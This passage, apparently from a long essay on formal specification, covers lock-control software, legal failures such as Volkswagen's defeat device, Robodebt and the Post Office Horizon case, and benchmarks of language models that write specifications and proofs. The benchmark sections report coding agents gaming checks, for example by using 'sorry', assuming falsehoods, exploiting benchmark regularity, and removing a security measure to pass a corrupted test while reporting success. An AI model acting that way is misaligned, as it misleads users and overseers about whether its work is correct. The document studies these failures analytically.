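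His clients at Galois present the same problem on a smaller scale. When asked to specify a large system, they may produce two slides or 7,000 pages of requirements. When Galois reports that the system departs from these, they may answer that it doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago. They often say they have never thought about whether some unusual behaviour should be allowed.

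### A green light in an emergency

The Princess Marijke locks lie between the Rhine and the canal to Amsterdam. When the river is high, a barrier closes to keep the water out and ships pass through one of two locks. *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour of the Princess Marijke lock complex* (Groote and Volk, 2025) gives a 374-line specification of the program that controls the gates, the barrier and the traffic lights. A model checker confirmed that the specification meets 53 requirements. One is that a gate opens only if the gates and sluices at the other end of the lock are closed, the water is level on both sides and the traffic lights do not show green.

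The specification also covers broken parts, which means choosing between dangers. Gates may normally move only while the lights show red. If the same rule applied to the flood barrier, one broken bulb could keep it open while the river rose. The barrier may therefore close once the program has sent the command to turn its lights red, whether or not they do.

A Dutch national standard requires the lights at a lock to turn red when an operator presses the emergency button. Groote and Volk asked whether an operator may turn them green again before the emergency is over. In temporal logic, the two readings would be:

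- **G** (emergency starts → red)
- **G** (emergency → red)

The first reading requires the lights to be red only at the moment the emergency starts, and the second requires them to stay red until it ends. Groote and Volk asked experts, who said only that the question was interesting and relevant. They chose the first reading because an earlier model had allowed green lights during an emergency, but they call this unnatural and think the matter needs discussion.

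They conclude that nobody has defined the "desired behaviour" of the locks. Their evidence is limited because they had only a few conversations with experts and deliberately avoided more, so as not to draw out information the operators might want to keep confidential. The people responsible for the locks may have settled some of these questions in documents that aren't public. But an engineer who programs the lights has to choose between the two readings without guidance from the published standard.

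The earlier model shows why a second set of requirements is useful. Its developers wrote down requirements and had a computer generate the control program from them, which prevented slips in hand-written code. But they forgot at least one requirement, so the generated program could start motors during an emergency. Their simulations did not reveal this, and they learned of it from Groote and Volk.

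Groote and Volk admit to mistakes, including typing errors, and say that checking the 53 requirements led them to correct the model several times. The requirements also have to be written as formulas, one of which is more than 200 lines long. The experiments with single-line formulas give little reason to be confident that readers would notice an error in one that long. The results also apply only to the model, and nobody has shown that the software running at the locks behaves the same way.

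### What makes a system specifiable

Dodds writes that useful formal specifications tend to use fairly simple mathematics and help people reason about the system. They also tend to describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else. Designers and users usually agree that the specifications are right, and the specifications usually change little when the system changes.

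A compiler has all of these features. It turns program text into machine code, people largely agree on what a correct translation is, and the C language changes slowly. Dodds thinks verifying such systems is merely expensive. With enough money, mathematicians could verify GCC, a compiler far larger than CompCert, but they couldn't begin on a web browser because nobody can define one mathematically. If AI makes proofs cheap, he expects people to verify every compiler and microkernel quickly and then get stuck on systems they can't specify.

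The locks have a clear boundary of buttons, sensors and motors, and their mathematics is simple, but agreement is missing in places. The rules on lorry drivers' hours are similar, but they have an advantage over PDF because a legislature or court has the authority to decide which week a Sunday-night drive belongs to. Tax rules have this advantage too, and most of their mathematics is arithmetic. But parliaments amend them every year, and experience with seL4 suggests that even a short amendment can take a lot of work to verify if it invalidates assumptions elsewhere in the proof.

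Verified systems are weak evidence about software in general, because people chose them for being small, important and suited to proof, and then adapted them further. The seL4 team made 54 changes to its C code only to make the proof easier. Running several computations at once on the same machine is common in commercial software and hard to verify, and none of the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied did it.

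Failed attempts are less well known. Klein and colleagues mention a project at the University of California in the late 1970s that spent five person-years completing 90 per cent of its specification but only 20 per cent of its proofs of the code. A later German project set out to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's program for running several operating systems on one computer, but instead demonstrated its methods on a small, simplified version.

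People also choose which parts of a system to verify. The three verified prototypes had proofs for their protocols, where theory was well developed and mistakes can corrupt data on every machine. In the unverified systems, only 12 of the 555 reported bugs were in the protocols. The code that stores data on each machine had 230, and the tools administrators use to manage the system had 160.

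## Cases in which software and law diverged

The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in research prototypes and harmed nobody. In other cases, people have lost their savings, their businesses and sometimes their freedom because software differed from the rules that applied to it. Programmers made mistakes in the British Post Office's software and in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program. The code in Australia's Robodebt scheme correctly carried out unlawful instructions. Volkswagen engineers wrote software to evade a rule.

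Case reports cannot show how often software diverges from the law, because journalists, courts and inquiries investigate failures rather than programs that work correctly. Some failures also go unreported. If a program wrongly takes four dollars from each of a million people, none of them may have enough reason to sue. None of the four systems had a formally specified version to compare it with, so whether a specification would have prevented the harm remains open to argument.

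### Cars that recognised the test

American law limited a new diesel car's emissions of nitrogen oxides to 0.07 grams per mile over its useful life. Officials measured them in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and followed a fixed schedule of speeds. Regulators had foreseen that a manufacturer might design a car just to pass the test, so they prohibited "defeat devices", meaning any device or software that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. The ban had a few exceptions, such as for protecting the engine from damage.

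According to a notice that the US Environmental Protection Agency sent Volkswagen in September 2015, the company's software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure to work out whether the car was in a laboratory. In a laboratory test, for instance, the wheels turn on rollers but nobody steers. If the readings matched the test, the emission controls worked fully. Otherwise the software switched to a road setting, in which the car emitted 10 to 40 times as much.

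Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads with onboard equipment. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and admitted to the software only when regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models.

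The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, in addition to a civil settlement worth up to $14.7 billion. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud. The definition of a defeat device covered this software without mentioning steering wheels or air pressure, because it describes an effect. Since September 2017 the European Union has also required new models to pass a road test, at first with an allowance of 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

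A formal specification in the hands of Volkswagen's engineers would have changed nothing. They could have specified both settings and proved that the car switched between them reliably. A regulator could have used one, however. Pedro D'Argenio, Gilles Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is Your Software on Dope?*, define a "clean" program roughly as one for which:

if distance(trip, test) ≤ *k*<sub>in</sub>, then distance(emissions on the trip, emissions in the test) ≤ *k*<sub>out</sub>

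Suppose the regulator sets *k*<sub>in</sub> at 10 km/h and *k*<sub>out</sub> at 50 milligrams per kilometre. A drive that follows the test schedule 5 km/h too fast may then emit at most 50 milligrams per kilometre more than the test did. A car that stops recognising the test at that speed and emits ten times as much would fail. But a manufacturer who knows the limits can have the software switch when the car is 11 km/h off the schedule, so someone has to choose them well. Unlike the researchers who measured emissions with equipment in the boot, a regulator relying on a proof would also need a model of the engine's chemistry and assurance that the code it examined was the code in the cars.

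Volkswagen exploited what Krentsel and colleagues call an evaluation gap, because the requirement applied to driving on the road and the check didn't cover it. The agent that wrote the key-value store that kept no values exploited the regularity of its benchmark in much the same way, though nobody had told it to cheat.

### One income, divided by twenty-six

Australian law sets unemployment benefit by the fortnight. Claimants report their earnings for each fortnight, and the benefit falls as those earnings rise. To recover an overpayment, the government needs evidence that the claimant earned too much in a fortnight for which it paid benefit.

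The Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared the incomes that benefit claimants had reported with those their employers had declared to the tax office. Employers usually gave a single figure for a whole year or period of employment. If the figures did not match and the claimant couldn't produce payslips, sometimes from years earlier, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and recalculated the benefit.

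In a simplified example, a benefit pays 500 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. A woman is unemployed for half the year and then finds a job.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
| Benefit she claimed and received | $500 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $50 | $50 |

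She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But averaging makes it appear that she should have received only 50 dollars in each of the first 13 fortnights, which produces a debt of 13 × 450 = 5,850 dollars.

Averaging can also hide a real debt. Suppose a man receives a benefit of 500 dollars in each of 26 fortnights and earns an undeclared 200 dollars in 13 of them. He was entitled to only 450 dollars in those 13, so he owes 650 dollars. But his earnings average 100 dollars a fortnight, which doesn't reduce the benefit, so averaging shows no debt. The method is guaranteed to be correct only for people whose earnings never change.

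Claimants and welfare lawyers protested from late 2016. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, decided that an average alone could not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in later cases. The government did not appeal, but it kept using averages, and the tribunal did not publish such decisions. As with contested tachograph fines, a successful appeal helped only the person who brought it, and the software processed everyone else's case as before.

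In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was invalid. When he approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at about 1.76 billion Australian dollars, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million of that amount. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another 475 million.

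The scheme's arithmetic, including the division by 26, was correct. If someone had written its rule as a formal specification, they could have proved that the program met it. Translating the statute itself would have been more useful. The statute's function takes a list of 26 fortnightly incomes, but the tax record contains only one number, so a programmer would have to write another function to turn that number into 26. In a language such as Catala, where programmers place each piece of code under the article it implements, there would have been no article to put that function under.

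But the royal commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Officials went ahead anyway. They had already read in English what a formal translation would have shown, so the translation could have prevented the harm only if someone outside the department had been able to insist on it.

### The Post Office's accounts

An English prosecutor has to prove theft or false accounting beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors of subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most British post offices, usually relied on accounts from a computer system called Horizon. If Horizon showed more money in a branch than there was in the safe, the difference looked like theft.

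Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show, before they could use computer evidence, that nobody had used the computer improperly and that "at all material times the computer was operating properly" (quoted in Solicitors Journal, *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*). Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, and the Post Office had supported the repeal. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Post Office introduced Horizon in 1999 and began prosecuting people on the basis of Horizon's records in 2000.

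Horizon had errors that its users could not see. In October 2015, too late to figure in these prosecutions, a branch in the Scottish village of Dalmellington recorded receiving 8,000 pounds in cash. The screen did not change when the user pressed Enter, so she pressed it again. Horizon entered the amount four times, and the accounts showed 24,000 pounds more than the branch had received. Staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

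In 2009 reporters published the stories of seven subpostmasters, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The Post Office later spent more than 100 million pounds fighting a group of subpostmasters in the High Court. The subpostmasters won in 2019, when Justice Peter Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. The Post Office had known of bugs but had not disclosed them to the people it prosecuted.

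The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In May 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of overturning the rest by statute. According to Flinders's *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*, that legislation was meant to cover about 900 convictions. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion by 30 September 2026.

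A formal specification might well have prevented the error at Dalmellington. The requirement that Horizon record each delivery of cash once, however often the user presses Enter, is short, and a proof could cover every sequence of keys. But someone would still have had to think of that requirement, and IronFleet's specification, which specialists wrote, left out almost the same one. A proof about the program also would not have covered Fujitsu's staff changing the accounts by hand.

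The convictions also had other causes. A shortfall becomes a criminal case only when somebody trusts the record over the person, and the Post Office did so while withholding reasons to doubt the record. A proof could even have made matters worse, because a subpostmaster complaining about an unverified part of the system would have had to challenge a program that prosecutors could call mathematically correct.

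### The presumption that computers work

In theory, a defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence that the computer was faulty, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that people without access to the system can rarely get such evidence. The barrister Paul Marshall, cited in Solicitors Journal, attributes the Law Commission's mistake to its beliefs that operators cause most computer errors and that most errors are apparent to the operator. At Dalmellington, the user could see that something was wrong with the screen, but the cause was in code she could not inspect. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby adds that computers are so impressive that questioning their reliability in court can seem a waste of time.

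In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for comments on changing the rule, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports the ministry's caution that no rule of evidence would deal with a prosecutor who deliberately withholds documents. This is a fair point about the Post Office, but a prosecutor who has to show that a system works must at least produce something for the defence to examine.

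In the House of Lords, Baroness Chakrabarti then tried twice to change the law through a bill on victims and courts. In February 2026 she proposed restoring section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), but withdrew the amendment. In March she proposed a milder one, which would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew this too, after the minister promised further work on the rules of criminal procedure.

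Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, had expected this outcome. According to Parallel Parliament, he said in the March debate that changing the procedural rules might be right but would leave in place the "absurdity" of presuming computers reliable.

The usual argument against reform is that almost every prosecution now involves a computer, so proving each one reliable would cause long delays. In a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, Baroness Kidron used the same fact to argue for reform, asking how computer evidence can remain "above the law" if it is everywhere. Arbuthnot mentioned a letter in which the minister said that France requires digital evidence to be shown reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He observed that courts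 in both countries still function. The March amendment also largely removed the concern about delay, because it required no proof for a text message or a bank statement that both sides accepted.

Fear of delay nevertheless shaped what followed. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case. The committee approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The amendments are meant to promote compliance with two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One of them, section 129, requires proof that the information people entered into a machine was accurate, but it preserves the presumption that the machine itself was properly set. Proof of accurate input would not have exposed the error at Dalmellington, because the user there had entered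 the right amount.

The next set of amendments, the *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* of 29 June, does not change the part on hearsay, where evidence of this kind belongs. The presumption remains in force because both attempts to abolish it by statute failed and procedural rules cannot abolish it.

Restoring section 69 might achieve less than its supporters hope. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a prosecutor could satisfy the section by calling a witness who was familiar with the computer, even if that witness was not an expert. In that case a store detective had testified that the tills were working. Flinders describes Patricia Owen, a subpostmistress convicted of stealing 6,000 pounds in 1998, when section 69 was still law. She had used Capture, an earlier accounting program. Forensic investigators later found a "reasonable likelihood" that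 Capture had caused shortfalls. Owen died in 2003. In 2026 her family was still waiting for the Court of Appeal, and no court had overturned a Capture conviction.

A requirement that a computer be "operating properly" also depends on a definition of proper operation. If there is a written specification, formal or not, an expert can compare the system's behaviour with it, and the defence can ask for the results. Without one, the court has little to go on except a witness's impression that nothing seemed wrong.

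### A fund whose terms were its code

The DAO was a smart contract, a program that holds and transfers assets on a blockchain (a shared ledger kept on many computers). In the spring of 2016, it raised about 150 million dollars' worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Investors were to vote on which projects to fund, and anyone who disagreed could leave with their share. A website explained this in English, but under its terms the explanation was only educational, and the code took priority wherever the two differed.

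The part that let investors leave contained a mistake. In simplified form, it was:

```
amount = balance[investor]
send(investor, amount)
balance[investor] = 0
```

On Ethereum an investor can be another program, and sending it ether runs that program's code. The attacker's program responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal. Because the third line had not yet run, the balance was unchanged and The DAO paid again. An investor with a balance of 100 could collect 1,000 in ten rounds before The DAO first set the balance to zero. The error was similar to that of the two cash machines that paid out 160 euros, except that The DAO's program interrupted itself. Swapping the last two lines would have prevented the repeated payments.

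On 17 June 2016, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than 50 million dollars, from The DAO. The ledger is public, so people saw it happening. A programmer had described the kind of error the attacker exploited in a blog post eight days earlier, and a founder of the company that wrote The DAO's code had replied that no funds were at risk.

The DAO's rules kept the stolen ether locked for some weeks. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that taking it was a legitimate use of the code under the fund's own terms. No court ruled on that claim. Instead, in July, most of the people running Ethereum's software installed a version that moved the ether to a new contract, from which investors could reclaim their money. A minority refused and continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the proceeds. A year later the US Securities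 and Exchange Commission concluded that The DAO's tokens had been securities, so American investment law had applied to the fund regardless of its terms about code.

In *All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous* (2019), Grimmelmann used this case to argue that a smart contract, too, gets its meaning by agreement, because the network's users decide which software to run. In July 2016 they switched to different software, which changed the contract's effect even though its text stayed the same.

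"Ambiguous" is a strong word for this, because each of the two ledgers records one result and Ethereum's users disagreed only about which ledger to accept. But Grimmelmann was right that the code's result could be altered afterwards, and investors had put money in partly because they believed it couldn't be.

A formal specification would probably have exposed the flaw. The property "no investor ever receives more than their share" is easy to write, and an attempt to prove it would have failed at the second line if the model allowed a recipient's program to run during a payment. If the model treated a payment as a single uninterrupted step, the proof would have succeeded despite the flaw. The terms created a different problem. If the code is the entire agreement, the code cannot violate it, and an investor with 100 who withdrew 1,000 did something the agreement allowed. Calling the withdrawal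 an error requires a separate statement of what the parties wanted, such as the English explanation that the terms had made subordinate to the code.

### Defendants who pointed to the code

American prosecutors have since charged several people who took money from smart contracts or the software around them. In February 2025, they charged Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian mathematician, with taking about 65 million dollars from two trading platforms. He had publicly defended the first transaction as a trade that the code allowed.

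The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno went on trial in New York in October 2025. Ethereum adds transactions to its ledger in blocks. Some traders run bots that look for large pending purchases, buy just before them and sell just after at a higher price. Prosecutors said that the brothers had baited these bots, used a flaw in another program to see the contents of a block too early, and rearranged it so that the bots lost about 25 million dollars. The defence argued that the brothers had outwitted aggressive traders in a market that had no rule against it. Prosecutors replied that the brothers had obtained the contents by sending a false signature, which was a lie even if the software accepted it. The jurors could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November. Prosecutors asked for a new trial in 2026.

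In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about 110 million dollars in cryptocurrency from Mango Markets, a platform that automatically lent money to anyone who deposited enough collateral. He bought the platform's own token until its price had risen more than tenfold, then borrowed against his holdings. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict in May 2025. He vacated two of the three convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of the third charge, wire fraud, because the evidence did not show that Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango Markets. The platform had no rule requiring borrowers to repay, and Eisenberg was not asked about his intentions.

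A proof that the software met its specification would not have stopped Eisenberg. Suppose a platform's specification limits each borrower to half the quoted value of their collateral. A borrower with 100 million tokens at 4 cents has collateral worth 4 million dollars and may borrow 2 million. If the borrower's own purchases push the price to 50 cents, the same tokens are worth 50 million and support a loan of 25 million. When the price falls back to 4 cents, the platform is left with collateral worth 4 million. Every loan met the specification when the program made it. But the specification relied on the assumption that the tokens would sell for roughly the quoted price, and a borrower with enough money could make that assumption false.

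## Tests of language models that write specifications, code and proofs

Systems like Horizon rarely have a formal specification, let alone a proof, partly because producing them takes so much work. The proof of seL4 alone took more than 20 person-years. Language models may remove much of that work. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel moved a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks, whereas Leroy's original CompCert took about three person-years. The port was an easier task because it started from a finished design with its theorems already stated, but six weeks is still very little time for a compiler with a proof.

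If proofs become this easy to produce, a ministry could require one with every new version of its benefits program. That would close the evaluation gap in many places where we now rely only on tests, but somebody would still have to decide what to prove.

### Models that receive the specification

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines "vericoding" as a task in which a model receives a formal specification and must write a program together with a proof that it meets the specification. The paper contrasts this with "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from an informal description, without a proof. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, about half of them new. One calls for a program that takes two binary numbers, each written as a list of zeros and ones, and returns their sum in the same form. The specification defines how to read a list as a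 number, but the model has to devise the method of addition and prove it correct.

The tasks come in three languages. In Dafny, programmers write preconditions and postconditions beside the code, and an automatic solver looks for the proof. Verus does the same for programs in Rust. In Lean, the model must write the proof steps itself. On most tasks, each of nine models had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages between attempts.

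| Language | Tasks solved by at least one of nine models | Tasks solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Verus | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

The paper's abstract gives the higher figures, which overstate what a user with one model would have got. Verus was harder than Dafny partly because Rust's integers have a fixed size, so a proof must also show that no sum is too large to fit.

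These results date from September 2025, and models have improved quickly on at least one related task. DafnyBench has 782 programs with specifications, and the model must add the hints, such as loop invariants, that the solver needs. The best model succeeded on 68 per cent of the programs in mid-2024, and Bursuc and colleagues measured 89 per cent a year later. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached 93 per cent with a system that repeatedly repairs its own failed attempts.

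A model can also get past a proof checker without proving anything. In Lean it can write `sorry`, which makes the checker accept a statement for now, and in Dafny it can assume something false, from which everything follows. It can also replace the postcondition with "true". Bursuc and colleagues reject answers that contain such tricks and don't let the model edit the specification. They also expected a model to open a comment before the specification and close it afterwards, so that the checker would skip the specification, but none did.

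When they inspected a sample of successes by hand, they found a more troubling problem with honest answers. Roughly 9 per cent of the sample had a specification that was too weak, and another 15 per cent had one that a model had translated badly from another language. In about a quarter of the sample, then, the proof was valid but established something other than the intended property.

### Deleting one item from a list

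A weak specification is easy to write even for a tiny program. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, collected 189 programming tasks in Lean, one of which is to delete the item at a given position from a list. Lean counts positions from 0, so deleting position 2 from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 leaves 1, 2, 4, 5. Suppose that a model has to write the specification and offers this postcondition:

length(output) = length(input) − 1

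The statement is true of every correct deletion, but also of a program that ignores the items and returns the right number of zeros. The proof for that program takes a line or two, and the proof checker would be right to accept it. The sorting specification that let a program return 7, 7, 7 had the same mistake.

VERINA detects such specifications with negative tests, which are wrong outputs that a good specification must reject. The full specification for the deletion task has three conditions: the output is one item shorter, the items before the deleted position are unchanged, and the items after it have moved up one place. The table lists the benchmark's own test outputs and shows the result for each as the conditions are added one at a time.

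| Output | Length only | Length and earlier items | All three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 5 (correct) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1, 2, 4 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 4, 5 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 1, 2, 4, 4 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

The length condition accepts two wrong outputs, which shows that it is too weak before anyone has written a program or a proof. Positive tests catch the opposite mistake, a specification that rejects valid cases. A precondition such as "the position is less than 0" would make every program correct, since no input satisfies it, but it would exclude the legitimate request to delete position 2.

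The median VERINA task has 12 negative tests, which the researchers made by altering correct ones. Making them therefore requires knowing the right answers first, and a weakness that no test covers goes undetected.

Without such a check, a success rate can mean very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an existing system in which a model writes programs in Dafny for later translation into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short programming problems. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the answers, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted answers had no postcondition, so the verifier had established properties such as termination but nothing about the result. Only 1.9 per cent had a postcondition that used a definition from the task's separate specification. The remaining 3.4 per cent had some other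 postcondition, which may or may not have been good.

Vempaty and colleagues object to reporting the verifier's acceptance as if it established that a program is correct. They don't blame the system's designers, who had never asked the model for postconditions. Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every proof to refer to the specification, but 11 per cent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems and 15 per cent on another. The most likely cause is a specification that misses part of the requirement, although a faulty test or translation could also be responsible.

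### When the model also writes the specification

In VERINA's first results, from 2025, the best general model wrote correct code for 73 per cent of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 52 per cent, but completed only 5 per cent of the proofs on the first try. At the time, people could reasonably conclude that proof was the bottleneck.

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, set a stricter test with 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. The model has to do four things:

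1. Write a formal specification from an English description.
2. Prove that this specification is equivalent to one that a person wrote, which the model could not see during the first step.
3. Write a program.
4. Prove that the program meets the human specification.

The second step prevents the model from choosing a specification that is easy to satisfy. If a specification computes the answer, a model can copy it into the program and the proof becomes trivial, so Thakur and colleagues wrote theirs as logical conditions that Lean cannot run. Each specification took about 25 minutes to write and another 15 to review. In 2025 no system solved more than one of the 161 problems.

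Both sets of scores are now out of date. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) had a model write specifications for 187 of VERINA's tasks, and Lean confirmed that 180 were equivalent to the human-written ones. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three newer agent systems on CLEVER, with better tools and more time than the systems originally tested had. The best solved 59 problems under the original rules.

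They then examined why the agents failed on the rest, and found that the human specifications were arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 problems. CLEVER's authors reviewed these findings one by one and accepted them all. In 21 problems the author had misinterpreted the English description. More often, in 48 problems, the mistake lay in how the author had expressed a condition in Lean. The most common slip of this kind, in 15 problems, was to write "and" where "if … then" belonged. For example, someone who means "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest item" might write:

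the list is not empty *and* the result is its largest item

For an empty list, this is false whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it. In 12 other problems, Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently than its writer intended. The people who wrote these formulas knew Lean and checked each other's work, but they made the same kind of mistake that people made when reading and writing temporal logic in experiments.

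Proving programs correct did not reliably reveal these errors. The system based on Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty specifications, usually because the fault had made the specification too weak. Comparing two independently written specifications exposed far more errors, but this check can also fail. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if every program that meets one also meets the other. "The output is greater than itself" and "the output is both odd and even" therefore count as equivalent, because no program meets either. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring a program that satisfies each specification, which would rule them out.

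In 13 more problems the human specification was sound, but the English description also allowed other readings, and the agents had formalised one of those. The researchers asked Claude to list every admissible reading of each problem it had not yet matched. On the 80 problems with a sound reference, this raised the number of matches only from 61 to 65. Most disagreements concerned inputs at the edge of what the description covered, where its author may have had no particular intention.

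The agents' scores therefore depend on who decides what a description means. When Claude wrote its own specification and proved a program against it, it solved 151 problems if any defensible reading of the description counted, and 60 if the reading had to match the human one. The agents themselves judged which readings were defensible, though the researchers inspected Claude's judgments. A ministry that asked a model to formalise a benefits statute would get a valid proof for one defensible reading, but would have no reference specification to compare that reading with. For Article 6(1) on lorry drivers' hours, the model would have to assign the Sunday-night drive to one week or the other, as the programmers do now.

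Longer problems remain hard for language models. *VeriContest* (2026) uses problems from programming competitions, with solutions in Rust and proofs in Verus, and tests each postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs. Vempaty and colleagues report that the best previously published result for going from a description to a verified program on 687 of these problems was 5.5 per cent, by GPT-5.5. Their own system reached 7.8 per cent, but with different budgets for attempts and repairs. A high score on VERINA or CLEVER is thus a poor guide to what a model can do with a program of realistic size. *Vero* (2026) extends the tests to whole repositories of verified software.

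### Tests that contradict the request

Most coding agents aim to pass tests rather than to prove their code correct. If a test contradicts what the user asked for, an agent may follow the test. In one example from Biyani and Dvijotham, the user asked an agent to keep a security measure that resets a visitor's session, but a corrupted test would pass only if the measure was removed. The agent removed it and reported that all tests passed.

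SpecGuard looks for conflicts between a problem report and its tests before an agent starts work. Its evaluation used 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, with a test in each task altered to contradict the report. First, a model reads the report and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that computes the intended result. The model then translates the tests into Lean separately. Finally, it writes a connector, code that feeds each test's input to the function and compares the output with the result the test requires.

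According to one report, the web framework Django should print years with four digits, so that the year 1 appears as "0001". The corrupted test passes only if the output is "001". Lean confirms that the function's result differs from "001", so any program that gives the same result as the function fails the test.

Across four models, SpecGuard found 57 to 73 per cent of the conflicts, and produced a Lean proof for about half of all the conflicts. It wrongly reported no conflict in 4.3 to 8.6 per cent of the corrupted tasks, and raised a false alarm in 3.4 to 12.0 per cent of the same tasks with their original tests. It reached no verdict on the remaining corrupted tasks, which was often right, because 51 of the 349 altered tests concerned behaviour that the report didn't mention. When asked directly whether a task was consistent, GPT-5.6 Sol raised fewer false alarms, but wrongly reported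 no conflict in 40 per cent of the corrupted tasks, compared with 8 per cent when it worked within SpecGuard.

Biyani and Dvijotham audited 99 of the wrong verdicts. In 69 per cent the error was in the connector, in 20 per cent in the specification and in 8 per cent in the translation of the test. None came from Lean's checking of the proof. That check left little room for error, because each theorem only states the result of a computation on a few given values. The connector is hard to get right because it must match two texts that a model wrote separately, which use different names and represent different things. For instance, a test may depend on database records while the function takes only a date. Tests that relied on such stored data led to wrong verdicts in 27 per cent of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

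Letting the first model see the tests would make the matching easier, but the model might then copy the corrupted demand into the specification. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues asked for the same independence between a program and its specification. This independence makes SpecGuard miss some conflicts. The tool found 17 to 25 percentage points more of them when the step that translates the tests received both the original and corrupted versions, which revealed the disputed demand.

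The tool can reach a correct verdict with a proof that does not support it. In a task from the drawing library matplotlib, the altered test required an error when a user saved a figure. The Lean specification had no way to represent an error, so the connector returned "fails" whatever the test contained. Lean accepted the theorem, which would have held for any other test. A specialist who examined 60 of the proved conflicts judged 52 to be faithful to the original task. The tool had less success outside the benchmark, where it identified nine of 22 genuine conflicts that the researchers had collected from GitHub, missed one, and gave no verdict on 12.

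### English as the program

Some programmers now skip formal notation and maintain an English specification instead of the code, since a model can regenerate the code from it. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, tried this with a 926-word description, written by a language model, of a coding agent. Claude Code turned the description into a Python program. Monperrus then gave that program the same description, and it produced a second coding agent. He concludes that engineers should review the specification and treat the code as disposable.

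The evidence for this is slight. It consists of two programs, which Monperrus checked only by inspection, and he leaves open whether the method works for specifications of 10,000 words or more. The larger difficulty is that English has no formal semantics, so anything the text doesn't specify depends on the model. Suppose a bank keeps only the sentence "The machine refuses requests above the available balance" and regenerates its program from it every year. A new model may stop counting uncleared cheques towards the balance, and customers would then notice a change even though nobody had edited the text.

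Monperrus recommends giving the specification to two engineers or two models and comparing how their programs behave. The comparison would expose many ambiguities, as it did when 52 programmers automated the same speed limits. But models trained on similar texts may resolve an ambiguity the same way, and the comparison would then miss it. He also warns that a compromised model could insert the same flaw into every program it generates, as Thompson's compiler did.

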